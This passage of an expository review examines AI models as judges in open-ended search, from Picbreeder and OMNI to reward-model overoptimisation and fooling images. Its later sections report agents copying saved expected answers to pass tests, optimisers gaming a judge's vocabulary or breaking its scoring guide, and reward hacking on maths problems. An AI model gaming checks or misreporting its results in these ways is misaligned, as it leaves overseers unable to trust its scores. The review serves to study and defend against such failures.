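Coverage depends on relatively few images. The procedure always picks the farthest image next, so the 100 chosen images and the worst-covered one are all at least r apart. A coverage of 0.66 guarantees that 101 images differ by at least that much, but the other 1,899 in an archive of 2,000 could all be copies of a single image. Such an archive contains 200 to 400 noise patterns. If their captions differ enough, all 101 images that determine semantic coverage could be unrecognisable noise.

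Recall also leaves out everything except the best match for each noun. Its scale is very compressed, because random images already score 0.080, or 90% of the human figure. That leaves a range of 0.009 between random images and those made by Picbreeder's users. A difference of 0.001 is about as large as the standard error and one-ninth of this range.

Neither measure captures how refined the typical image is. Semantic fidelity, a score in the appendix, comes closer because it averages how well each image matches its best noun. But an agent can raise this score by publishing one good picture over and over. Agents without memory did much the same, and they got the best scores in the memory comparison.

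Another problem is that models supply the measurements. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the selector in all the main conditions, and it also writes the captions used to measure semantic coverage. If it mistakes a tangle of ripples for a feathered mask when selecting, it may well repeat the mistake in the caption, and the error would then count as variety. The embedding model used to measure recall and visual coverage belongs to a different model family, but it could share some of the same weaknesses.

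Earle and colleagues knew which archive they were looking at, and they designed the measures to capture what they already thought was special about the human one. Its high scores therefore do not independently confirm their impression. They recommend studies with human judges, which could start by mixing images from both archives, hiding the source, and asking people what each image shows. People would disagree about what an image of noise shows, so noise would not get a high score.

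The human baseline is also a single archive, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if Picbreeder were run again with different users. The original users could browse well beyond the front page, saw titles and tags, and were not told to make familiar objects. Since recall measures familiar objects, the agents had the advantage of working towards a goal close to what the test measures.

These problems affect the comparison with people much more than the comparisons between agents. The default agent's repetitive archives, the soda cans at ten turns and the noise at 1,000 personalities are visible in the images, and each condition had six runs. People would probably have done better in the same situation, but the experiment does not establish this.

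### A model and people with the same starting population

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment or published a critique of it. Sheppard and colleagues briefly mention it as part of a growing literature on Picbreeder but don't assess it. A smaller project includes the controlled comparison that the Picbreeder study lacks.

In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) evolved soft virtual creatures made of up to 49 square blocks, some of which expand and contract. A compressed version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model saw pairs of creatures, each as a row of four snapshots, and chose the one that moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". The winners became parents. The model judged each pair twice with the positions swapped, and its choice counted only if it picked the same creature both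 times.

Nine students did the same task. Each received one word and one of the starting populations the model had used, then made 30 choices per generation for 20 generations, or 600 in all. Most found this a burden, and they reported more fatigue and less concentration afterwards.

In the first generation, the students and the model judged the same pairs. They agreed on 43% of pairs for "adorably", 56% for "solemnly" and 62% for "weirdly". With 90 pairs per word, random choices would usually agree on between 40% and 60%, so only "weirdly" shows agreement beyond chance. Yet the creatures that evolved were broadly similar. Whether the students or the model did the selecting, "weirdly" led to bodies that spread wide open and "solemnly" to nearly square ones that barely moved.

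The model and the students can have low agreement on single pairs and still reach similar results after 20 generations. Random creatures probably differ little in solemnity, so most early choices are nearly arbitrary and cancel out, while a weak preference that both selectors share accumulates. Preferences they do not share also accumulate. The model's solemn creatures often had hollow interiors, whereas the students preferred solid ones and cited the lack of empty space as a reason.

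The evidence that the final creatures were similar comes partly from Miyazaki and colleagues' own reading of the shapes and partly from descriptions written by Gemma, the same model that did the selecting. Each word had only three human runs, by three different people, so differences between individuals cannot be separated from differences between people and the model. The task also gave the students and the model a criterion, to look for something weird or solemn, while Picbreeder's users had to decide for themselves what was worth keeping.

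## Models that judge which tasks, simulations and research ideas are interesting

Researchers now use models to judge robot tasks, simulated worlds and research ideas, and in several of these systems a model also proposes the next candidate. A person can judge a picture by looking at it, but the value of these candidates depends much more on what happens when someone tries them.

### Why novelty is not enough

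An agent learning in a rich environment has endless tasks to choose from. A common approach favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, since these are neither too easy nor impossible. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) note in *OMNI* that this still leaves countless tasks that aren't worth learning. An agent could spend its whole training rearranging silverware and learn a little from each arrangement. Rewarding novelty doesn't help, because each arrangement is also new.

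Researchers have written many formulas to measure how interesting something is, but agents tend to find ways of scoring well without doing anything interesting. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They propose asking a language model instead, because people often write about what they find interesting or boring, and models learn from that writing. They expect that any model will also show faults once a search optimises against it, and suggest correcting it with further human feedback.

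### OMNI

Their method, OMNI, trains agents by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. With a fixed list of tasks, it works as follows:

1. At intervals, the program tests the agent on every task and calculates its learning progress.
2. The program moves the unsorted task with the highest success rate to a list of interesting tasks.
3. It gives the language model this list as things the agent can already do, and asks which of the remaining tasks are boring.
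4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has sorted every task.
5. It multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. The agent then trains on tasks drawn at random according to their weights.

The weights come from learning progress, which is

LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, with f(p) = 9p / (1 + 8p)

Here p_recent is a moving average of the agent's success rate, adjusted for what random actions would achieve, and p_gradual is a slower average of the same rate. The function f gives more weight to changes at low success rates. A rise from 10% to 20% increases f by 0.19, while a rise from 80% to 90% increases it by 0.015.

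A task counts as interesting unless the judge model rejects it, so the model mainly has to recognise tasks that would add little to what the agent can do.

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter (a two-dimensional version of Minecraft), BabyAI (a grid world with written instructions) and AI2-THOR (a realistic simulated kitchen). The kitchen had no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20%, or 60% in the kitchen.

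| Environment | Tasks available | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 1,128 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | unlimited | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The judge clearly helped the agents learn, but these results are weak evidence that it can identify what people find interesting. In Crafter, the researchers called 15 tasks interesting and made 90 boring ones by adding numbers, as in "collect 7 wood". The other 1,023 were stand-ins for impossible tasks. The prompt for the judge, GPT-3, contained worked examples in which repeating a mastered task with a different number was not interesting, so GPT-3 only had to extend that rule. The kitchen prompt had no such examples, but the competing methods there drew tasks at random, and most of those were too hard. OMNI may have done better because GPT-4 proposed feasible tasks, whether or not they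 were interesting.

OMNI also did about as well as an "oracle", a rule the researchers wrote themselves to define which tasks were interesting. They did not ask anyone else to rate the tasks.

In a further Crafter test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with sentence embeddings and treated tasks in the same cluster as repeats. The embeddings worked as well as the language model when the boring tasks differed only in number, but significantly worse when they also included combinations such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". An embedding can place a long combined sentence far from both of its parts, while a language model can infer that an agent able to do both parts gains little from doing them in turn. The result on combined tasks is the best evidence in the study that a model judge adds something to a measure of distance.

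The other test added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 classed these as boring, as most people would. But the agent did not know English and had to learn each wording separately, so it learned 307 tasks, compared with 389 with the oracle. After the researchers explained this in the prompt, the agent learned 393. A model that judges as most people would can therefore misjudge which tasks are worth learning for a particular agent.

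### OMNI-EPIC

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed the limits on the kinds of task by having language models write each one as a program, including the simulated world and the rewards. The system starts with three example tasks and repeats this loop:

1. It picks a random task from its archive and retrieves similar ones, up to five that the agent has learned and five that it has failed.
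2. A language model reads these and proposes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. The model writes the code. If the code doesn't run, it gets up to five attempts to fix it.
4. A different model compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
5. A simulated robot trains on the task for about an hour, starting from the skills it learned on the most similar solved task.
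6. A function written by the language model checks whether the robot succeeded. If so, the task joins the archive. If not, the model revises the task, and a task that still defeats the robot joins the archive as a failure.

Nothing in this loop tests whether a task is learnable before training. The system relies on the proposing model to learn from the failed tasks in the archive. In one run, the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, and later tasks with platforms no longer involved pushing things across them.

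The archive also supplies stepping stones. With the same amount of training per task, the robot learned a median of 63% of tasks when it built on earlier skills and 37% when it started from scratch each time.

Faldor and colleagues tested the parts of the system by removing either the archive or everything to do with interest. For long runs, they skipped training and assumed the robot would succeed at every task. They placed the tasks on a two-dimensional map of embeddings and counted the occupied squares. The full system filled more squares than either reduced version, with a reported p-value below 0.05. But they ran each version only three times, and if each run counts once, the exact form of their test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10.

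In five shorter runs with real training, the full system also produced more tasks that were new, solved and of suitable difficulty. This was true whether the count included all such tasks or only those a language model judged interesting, so the result doesn't depend on one model agreeing with another.

The version without interest lacked both the request for interesting tasks in step 2 and the check in step 4, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the check rejected only one. At least in that run, most of the selection for interest must have happened when the model proposed tasks.

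Removing other parts also hurt the results, although these tests seem to have been single runs. The robot learned seven tasks when the model that proposes tasks was not given earlier failures, and five when that model was given random tasks from the archive instead of similar ones. The robot learned none when the prompt no longer included the instruction to propose learnable tasks. That prompt also called for rich environments with many objects, which probably made the tasks harder in itself.

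Fifty participants in the study watched videos of the robot and said whether it had completed its task. They agreed with the automatic check 72.7% of the time. Neither OMNI study asked people which tasks they found interesting.

### Searching through simulated worlds

Artificial life is the study of simulations in which simple rules produce lifelike behaviour. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Researchers have mostly found good rules by intuition and trial and error. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, automate this with a method called ASAL, which uses CLIP to turn pictures of each simulation into embeddings. It can run three kinds of search:

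- **Matching a prompt.** The search looks for rules that produce a picture close to a written description. The description can also change over time. Asking for "one cell" and later "two cells" led to a rule under which a pattern copies itself.
- **Continuing to change.** The search looks for a world whose pictures keep differing from its own earlier ones.
- **Covering many kinds.** The search builds a set of worlds in which each one is as far as possible from its nearest neighbour. In each generation it mutates random members and keeps the most diverse subset.

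For the search for continuing change, let x_T be the embedding of the picture at time T and s the similarity between two embeddings. The open-endedness score of a world with rules θ is

score(θ) = average over T of [ max over T′ < T of s(x_T, x_T′) ]

For each moment, the program finds the most similar earlier picture and records how similar it is. The search minimises this score. A world that freezes or flickers between two patterns scores close to 1. Random static should also score high, because CLIP presumably gives one screen of static much the same embedding as another.

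The score measures novelty but not learnability, and the definition by Hughes and colleagues requires both. A world that jumped between unrelated pictures, like their example of a television that keeps changing channels, would score very highly. Simple rules make such jumps less likely, but the score doesn't penalise them.

Kumar and colleagues calculated the score for all 262,144 rules in a family that includes the Game of Life. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, which is encouraging, but as many as 13,000 other rules could rank above it. It is also famous partly for what people can build in it, and CLIP cannot detect that from a series of pictures.

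Kumar and colleagues did not run this search in Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life, or in Boids, which simulates flocks of birds, because early experiments suggested that novelty is hard to sustain there. They did use both in the search for many kinds of simulation, which found new forms resembling cells and bacteria in Lenia, and flocking, snaking and circling in Boids. The results looked more varied with CLIP than with pixel comparison, but the researchers judged this by eye, without independent human raters.

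### A second model that sets the targets

If people write all the prompts in advance, the search can't build on unexpected results. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) therefore added a second model to ASAL in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, and called the method ASAL++. ASAL first finds a Lenia world that matches a starting prompt. A small version of Gemma 3 is then given a video of that world and writes the next target, and ASAL continues from the best rules so far. In one version, each round aims only at the newest target, and in the other, at the whole sequence of targets so far.

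They ran each version from nine starting prompts, with eight rounds of 2,000 optimisation steps. They measured novelty as 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier picture, so a higher score means a more novel picture. Between the first and last rounds, the score rose by an average of 0.009 ± 0.004 with only the newest target and 0.002 ± 0.004 with the whole sequence.

The figure after the ± is the standard error over the nine starting prompts. Baid and colleagues treat the 0.009 as a real gain because it is more than two standard errors above zero, but the evidence is only suggestive. Calculated from unrounded figures, the gain is about 2.25 standard errors, short of the 2.31 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with nine runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.019. The score rose for seven of the nine prompts. If rises and falls were equally likely,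 there would be a 9% chance of at least seven rises.

Even if the gain is real, the new targets may not have caused it. The last round started from rules already optimised for 14,000 steps, whereas the first did not. Two fair comparisons would be to run ASAL for 16,000 steps on the original prompt and to replace Gemma's targets with random ones.

The gain is also small. The average score was 0.052, so the closest earlier picture typically had a similarity of about 0.95, and a gain of 0.009 lowers this to about 0.94. No human raters checked whether the difference is visible. In the study's favour, the search optimised the match to the prompts and not this score, so it did not directly select for pictures that exploit the score's errors.

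The score also misses much of what ASAL++ is meant to do, because it measures change within one world and not between rounds. Baid and colleagues saw the worlds change greatly between rounds when the search used only the newest target, but they did not measure this. They also saw that Gemma favoured words from biology. Given a world evolved to look like a pepperoni pizza, it suggested "pulsating bioluminescence". In a run that began with a flower and kept the whole sequence of targets, Gemma used the word "fragment" in each of the last four rounds.

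### Choosing research ideas

Models that judge research ideas usually read a proposal or a finished paper. The AI Scientist produces complete papers on AI topics and uses an automated reviewer. Google's AI co-scientist ranks hypotheses in a tournament. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) note in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* that most earlier evaluations of AI-generated ideas relied on language models or small groups of people.

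Their own idea generator also used a model judge. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which pairs ideas with similar records in each round. Ranking 1,000 ideas in five rounds takes 2,500 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 499,500.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 natural language processing researchers wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing their source. The reviewers judged the AI-generated ideas significantly more novel than those of human experts, though slightly less feasible.

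Si and colleagues tested whether these judgements still applied after the ideas were carried out. They recruited 43 researchers, each of whom chose a topic and received a random idea on it. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the results blind. The table gives average scores out of 10.

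| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria. The reversal in the final scores is less certain. It is significant on several criteria if each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. When the reviews of each idea are averaged, none of the differences in final scores is significant.

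Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. The researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups, all to the details of the experiments, and reviewers rated both groups as equally faithful to the original ideas. For six AI ideas, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. A reviewer of one of these proposals had been excited about the use of native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that a language model had judged the outputs instead. But leaving out all six ideas did not change the conclusions.

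The main reason seems to be that reviewers of a proposal have to guess. Many assumed that the method would work, and few noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements until they saw the experiments. Scores from before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, and excitement scores for the AI ideas were moderately negatively correlated.

All of these reviewers were people, so the study does not measure how well a model judges ideas. It does show that matching expert opinion is not enough, because a model that perfectly predicted what experts think of proposals would repeat their mistakes. The tournament may have made the problem worse. If polished descriptions impress models as well as people, then choosing the top-ranked of thousands of proposals favours ideas that look better than they are. Carrying out some of the proposals that lost the tournament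 as well would test this.

The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and covered only new ways of prompting language models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can propose. The difficulty of judging an untested idea is less likely to have changed.

Si and colleagues suggest training models on past experiments to predict results, or using the outcome of each experiment to guide the next round of ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* describes both as open problems. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews by language models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with expert reviews, a bias that would matter for open-ended search.

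### When a program can check the answer

In coding and mathematics, a search can often test each idea straight away, so a persuasive description doesn't help a slow algorithm or an invalid proof. Si and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, which found new algorithms for multiplying matrices. In this kind of evolutionary search, a language model proposes changes to a program, the computer runs and scores each new version, and the model then builds on the best ones. In mathematics, a proof checker verifies every step of a proof.

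The check has to be sound, though. OMNI-EPIC also tests success with code, but a language model writes that code for each new task, and people disagreed with the code's results more than a quarter of the time. A program that scores an algorithm on a few examples can miss failures on others. A proof checker is much stricter, but it can only confirm the statement it is given, which may differ slightly from the one the mathematician intended.

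Even a perfect test of correctness doesn't show which problems are worth working on. A proof checker will accept 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on forever, which is like collecting ever larger amounts of wood in Crafter. A model judge can help choose the problems and decide which correct results to build on. If it chooses badly, the search wastes time on dull problems, but its results are still correct. When the judge also decides whether an idea works, its mistakes can end up in the results.

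## How search exploits a judge's errors

A search that keeps the candidates a judge scores highest tends to keep the ones the judge overrates. This happens even if the judge's errors are random and unbiased. If some of the errors are very large, looking at more candidates can eventually make the results worse.

### Picking the best of n

Suppose a judge's score for a candidate is its true value plus an error. The true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors are independent of them and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s². A program generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

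Let m(n) be the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers. The scores have variance 1 + s², so the highest one averages m(n)√(1 + s²). True value and error contribute to a score in proportion to their variances, so on average true value makes up 1/(1 + s²) of it and error makes up the rest. For the chosen candidate, this gives

expected true value = m(n) / √(1 + s²)

expected error = m(n)s² / √(1 + s²)

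With s = 1, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the true values. For 15 candidates, the size of one Picbreeder screen, m(n) is about 1.74, so the top-scoring candidate's expected true value and expected error are both 1.23. For a million candidates, m(n) is about 4.86 and both are 3.44. Someone who saw only the scores would think the result had improved from 2.46 to 6.88, which is twice the real improvement.

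If a judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, they reduce the gain from selection but never turn it into a loss. Choosing from a million candidates still gives a much better result than choosing from 15.

### Rare, large errors

Suppose a different judge scores candidates without error, except that one in 10,000 has a feature that earns it a random bonus of 10 to 1,000 points. The table shows the expected true value of each judge's top choice.

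| Candidates | Normal errors (s = 1) | Rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.23 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.10 |

The second judge is better in a small search but almost useless in a large one. Among a million candidates, about 100 have the feature, and the one with the largest bonus wins regardless of its quality. Yet this judge would do far better on an ordinary test of agreement, because it would rank 100 random candidates perfectly 99% of the time.

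*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as their size grows. The proof concerns the average true value of candidates that score above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. When errors are independent of true value, this average falls back to that of the whole population if the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does. It rises without limit if the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit. The outcomes differ because, with heavy-tailed errors, an enormous score most likely comes from a single enormous error.

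Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger one's scores were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Sampling rarely turns up extremes, so they also searched directly for high-scoring text and found only modest scores. This is reassuring about those models, but the favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably are not.

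### Many generations

In a single pick, all the candidates come from the same starting distribution, so extreme ones are rare. In evolution, offspring resemble their parents, and each round of selection starts where the last one ended.

Suppose a judge's score is the true value plus an error, and each offspring's value and error differ from its parent's by independent standard normal steps. After 20 generations of keeping the highest-scoring of 15 offspring, the true value and the error are each expected to have risen by 20 × 1.23 = 24.6. This takes 300 judgements, whereas reaching the same score by picking once from a single generation would take more than 10²⁶⁰ candidates. Real searches improve less steadily because good mutations become harder to find, but they can still quickly leave the range in which anyone has tested the judge.

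The error builds up only if offspring inherit the trait that causes it, such as the darkness that Krol and McCormack's model seemed to favour. If the judge makes a new random error each time, the expected true value still reaches 24.6, but the expected error of the final choice is only 1.23. A tired person's inconsistent ratings may therefore do less harm than a model's small but consistent bias.

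Evolution can also reach a rare error in steps. Selecting only once finds a pattern that fools the judge only if the program happens to generate it. In evolution, a picture with part of the pattern may already score slightly higher than its neighbours, and its offspring can develop the rest.

### Pictures that fool a classifier

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* used much the same set-up as *Innovation Engines*, with networks like Picbreeder's drawing the pictures and a classifier scoring them. After 5,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence was 88.1%, similar to that for real photographs, and many pictures scored above 99.99%. But people who did not know the category would not have recognised most of them.

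The errors were systematic. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. A classifier only has to learn what distinguishes one category from the others, so a picture can score highly with a few telltale features and without the object's overall shape. Many pictures repeated one feature over and over, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly.

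The drawing method affected how easily the search found such pictures. When the researchers evolved each pixel separately, median confidence was only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although 45 categories had pictures scoring at least 99%. For recognisable images people had bred on Picbreeder, the classifier's first guess was often related to the name the user had given the image. The classifier could therefore recognise some good pictures, but the search found easier ways to get a high score.

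### Over-optimising a reward model

Language models show a similar effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large reward model standing in for people. They used its preferences to train smaller judges, then selected answers with the small judges and scored the results with the large one. For the best of n answers, the true score (the large model's) followed

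R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the starting model, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the strength of the effect that eventually reverses it. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

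The true score can decline slowly when a search picks only once. If it peaked at 100 answers, it would return to its starting level at about five million, according to the formula. Reinforcement learning changes the model at every step, much as evolution changes its population, and it moved the model much further from its starting point. The true score also reached a higher peak before it fell.

Independent normal errors cannot explain why true quality falls as selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that selection favors answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, and a judge trained on that data will keep giving them higher scores after extra length stops helping. Larger judges and more training data improved the results, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little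 better than chance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove it and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much selection a given amount of training data can support. A judge trained on M comparisons has seen at most 2M answers. In their simplified model it knows nothing about any others, so it cannot do better than to find the best of those it has seen. The expected maximum of n normal numbers grows roughly as √(2 ln n), which leads to an upper limit on the gain of

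σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread of true values and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question.

They then trained judges on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and let them choose among up to 8,192 answers. The highest true score rose approximately with √(ln M), although ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest judge. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%. The theory also implies that the number of candidates worth choosing from grows roughly in proportion to M. A judge trained on one user's few hundred choices would therefore support only a small search, unless it had already learned something relevant from other data.

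These experiments treat one model's preferences as the truth, so they leave out errors that models share but people do not. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), which is closer to open-ended search, used a language model to judge texts in a quality-diversity search, then asked people to rate the results. Among the highest-scoring texts, the model's scores no longer correlated with the human ratings. Krol and McCormack's judges also agreed least with the artist about the best drawings, even though no search had optimised against those judges.

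### Which errors a search finds first

A search can exploit an error only if it produces a candidate that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether this makes exploitation predictable. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another model deciding whether its answers were correct. They tracked 14 kinds of answer that contained no real mathematics but that some judges accepted. For each kind, they calculated

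exposure = answers per step × share of answers of this kind × chance that the judge accepts one

Each training step had 256 answers. If 4% were of a kind the judge should reject, and it accepted 60% of those, the model would receive about six undeserved rewards per step.

Search exploited the judge's errors in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first kind of answer to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. Exploitation also began earlier when exposure was high. No kind of answer spread in the main runs if it started below about two undeserved rewards per step.

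A judge's accuracy did not reliably predict whether the model would learn to exploit it during training. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge happened to accept more of the empty answers that the model was likely to produce.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, so a reward counts for more if the others fail. An empty answer that the judge accepted was worth about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. Evolution has a similar risk when there are no good candidates, because a flawed one then has little competition.

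Lyu and colleagues had to add the empty answers to the model's earlier training, because it almost never produced them by itself. They also used only one small model and known flaws. The results are therefore better evidence of which error comes first than of how often exploitation happens in practice. The principle should still apply to evolving pictures, where a judge that sometimes accepts noise is riskier with Picbreeder's networks than with a generator that rarely draws noise.

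### When a perfect score is misleading

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that improve their own instructions. One language model does a task, such as reviewing contracts, another judges the output, and an optimiser rewrites the instructions and keeps the version that scores best. Some agents passed all 47 cases in a contract test, but the same instructions passed only 68.1% in a sealed environment. The agents had found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers.

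Copying the answers was cheating, but it did not exploit an error by the judge, because they matched the expected ones. A better judge would have given the same score. Sealing the environment fixed the problem.

In another case the optimiser did exploit the judge, by changing the instructions so that every explanation used vocabulary the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, which looked the same as real progress on the scoreboard, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses.

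Errors can also come from the scoring software. One optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, after which the program could not read the judge's output and gave everything a default score of 3 out of 5. The average error against the reference ratings was 0.92 with these default scores, down from 0.96 with the judge's own, so the system kept the broken version.

These cases show that people need to find out why a score is rising before they decide what to fix. They do not establish how common such failures are, because they come from one developer's systems, with small test sets and single runs.

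### Are people safer judges?

People also make mistakes that a search can exploit, such as judging something by its appearance when its value depends on something else. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The expert reviewers in Si and colleagues' study overrated research proposals that did less well when someone carried them out.

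Pictures are different because they are judged mostly by how they look. If a few curves make nearly everyone see a face, the picture is a successful drawing of a face, even if the artist used a trick. People therefore have an advantage over models on Picbreeder partly because the standard is what people see, and people can rarely be wrong about that.

Another possible explanation is that people tire before a search goes far enough to find errors in their judgment. This is plausible for one person working alone, who usually stops after 10 or 20 generations, but less convincing for Picbreeder. By Secretan and colleagues' figures, Picbreeder's users together saw about two million images, over three times as many as the agents saw in each AI run. One user published about a third of the gallery, so if their sessions were of average length, that user alone saw about 700,000 images.

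Differences between people are a better explanation. If one user has a weakness for a certain texture, the next user will probably ignore that texture and branch from something else. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so each session can build on the errors of the last. But people share many tastes, and the user with a third of the gallery must have had plenty of chances to build on their own errors.

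People also notice when a result has become absurd. Someone breeding a starfish can see that the screen shows only orange and blue stripes, go back a few generations and look for something else. The ImageNet classifier could not reject an image as nonsense, because it had to divide its confidence among 1,000 categories, none of which was "nonsense". Current vision-language models can label a picture as noise, but that does not help if their instructions favor choosing it, as they did for some of the thousand personalities.

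Differences between human selectors, and their sense of the absurd, probably do more than fatigue to keep search from exploiting their errors, but no experiment has separated these effects. One could test fatigue by having a few people do the same selection task in many short sessions, with rest in between, and asking others to judge the results. If the results were still good after thousands of generations, fatigue would not be what protects human selectors.

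### Using several judges

Averaging several judges' scores reduces errors that they do not share. If k judges have errors with variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average has an error variance of

s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With s = 1 and a million candidates, one judge's choice has an expected true value of 3.44. Using three judges raises this to 4.21 if their errors are independent, but only to 3.77 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding judges cannot remove the part of the error they share.

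One fooling-image experiment used the average confidence of three classifiers as the judge. After 4,000 generations, the search had still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories, and the median confidence was 65.2%. The median with a single classifier was 88.1%, but those runs lasted 1,000 generations longer. Two of the three networks had nearly the same design, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that differ more.

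### Retraining and held-out judges

Another defence is to retrain the judge on the candidates that fooled it. When the researchers retrained the ImageNet classifier with an extra category for fooling images, its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same method failed on a simpler classifier for handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining.

However, the retrained classifier put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the extra category, which suggests that it had partly learned to reject the drawing style. That would be acceptable for a photo classifier but not for a judge meant to select such drawings.

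A held-out judge scores the results but has no influence on selection. If the selecting judge's scores keep rising while the held-out judge's scores fall, the search is probably exploiting an error. This check works best if the judges make different mistakes. When two ImageNet classifiers differed only in their random starting weights, they gave the same label to about 64% of the pictures evolved to fool one of them. Two classifiers with different designs gave the same label to about 19%. Disagreement alone does not prove exploitation, because these classifiers also made many mistakes on ordinary photographs.

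A second model can also look for cheating directly. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating on programming problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and missed no known cases. Other researchers had worse results with larger codebases, where cheating is harder to see. It is also probably easier to detect that a program has avoided its task than that a picture is less interesting than its score suggests.

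Held-out test cases, unlike held-out judges, test whether a judge is also accurate on new cases. In Wahi's results, a judge tuned on 15 software directories agreed exactly with the reference ratings 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. New cases would not have exposed the favoured vocabulary, though, because the same judge would have rewarded it there too. *JET* (2026), a method that evolves a judge and then uses it to guide the evolution of AI agents, chooses the judge on a private set of cases, checks it on another and then freezes it. Freezing a judge prevents it from changing to suit the results, but it also lets the search keep exploiting the same errors.

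### Fixed rules and clearer questions

Ordinary code can reject some bad candidates regardless of the judge's score. Wahi's systems checked, for example, that new instructions still produced readable output and did not tell the agent to look at files. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, the checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had lowered the pass rate, and one involved the missing scoring guide. There was no comparison group, so it is unknown how much harm the 13 changes would have done. Wahi also recommends planting a test case that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating.

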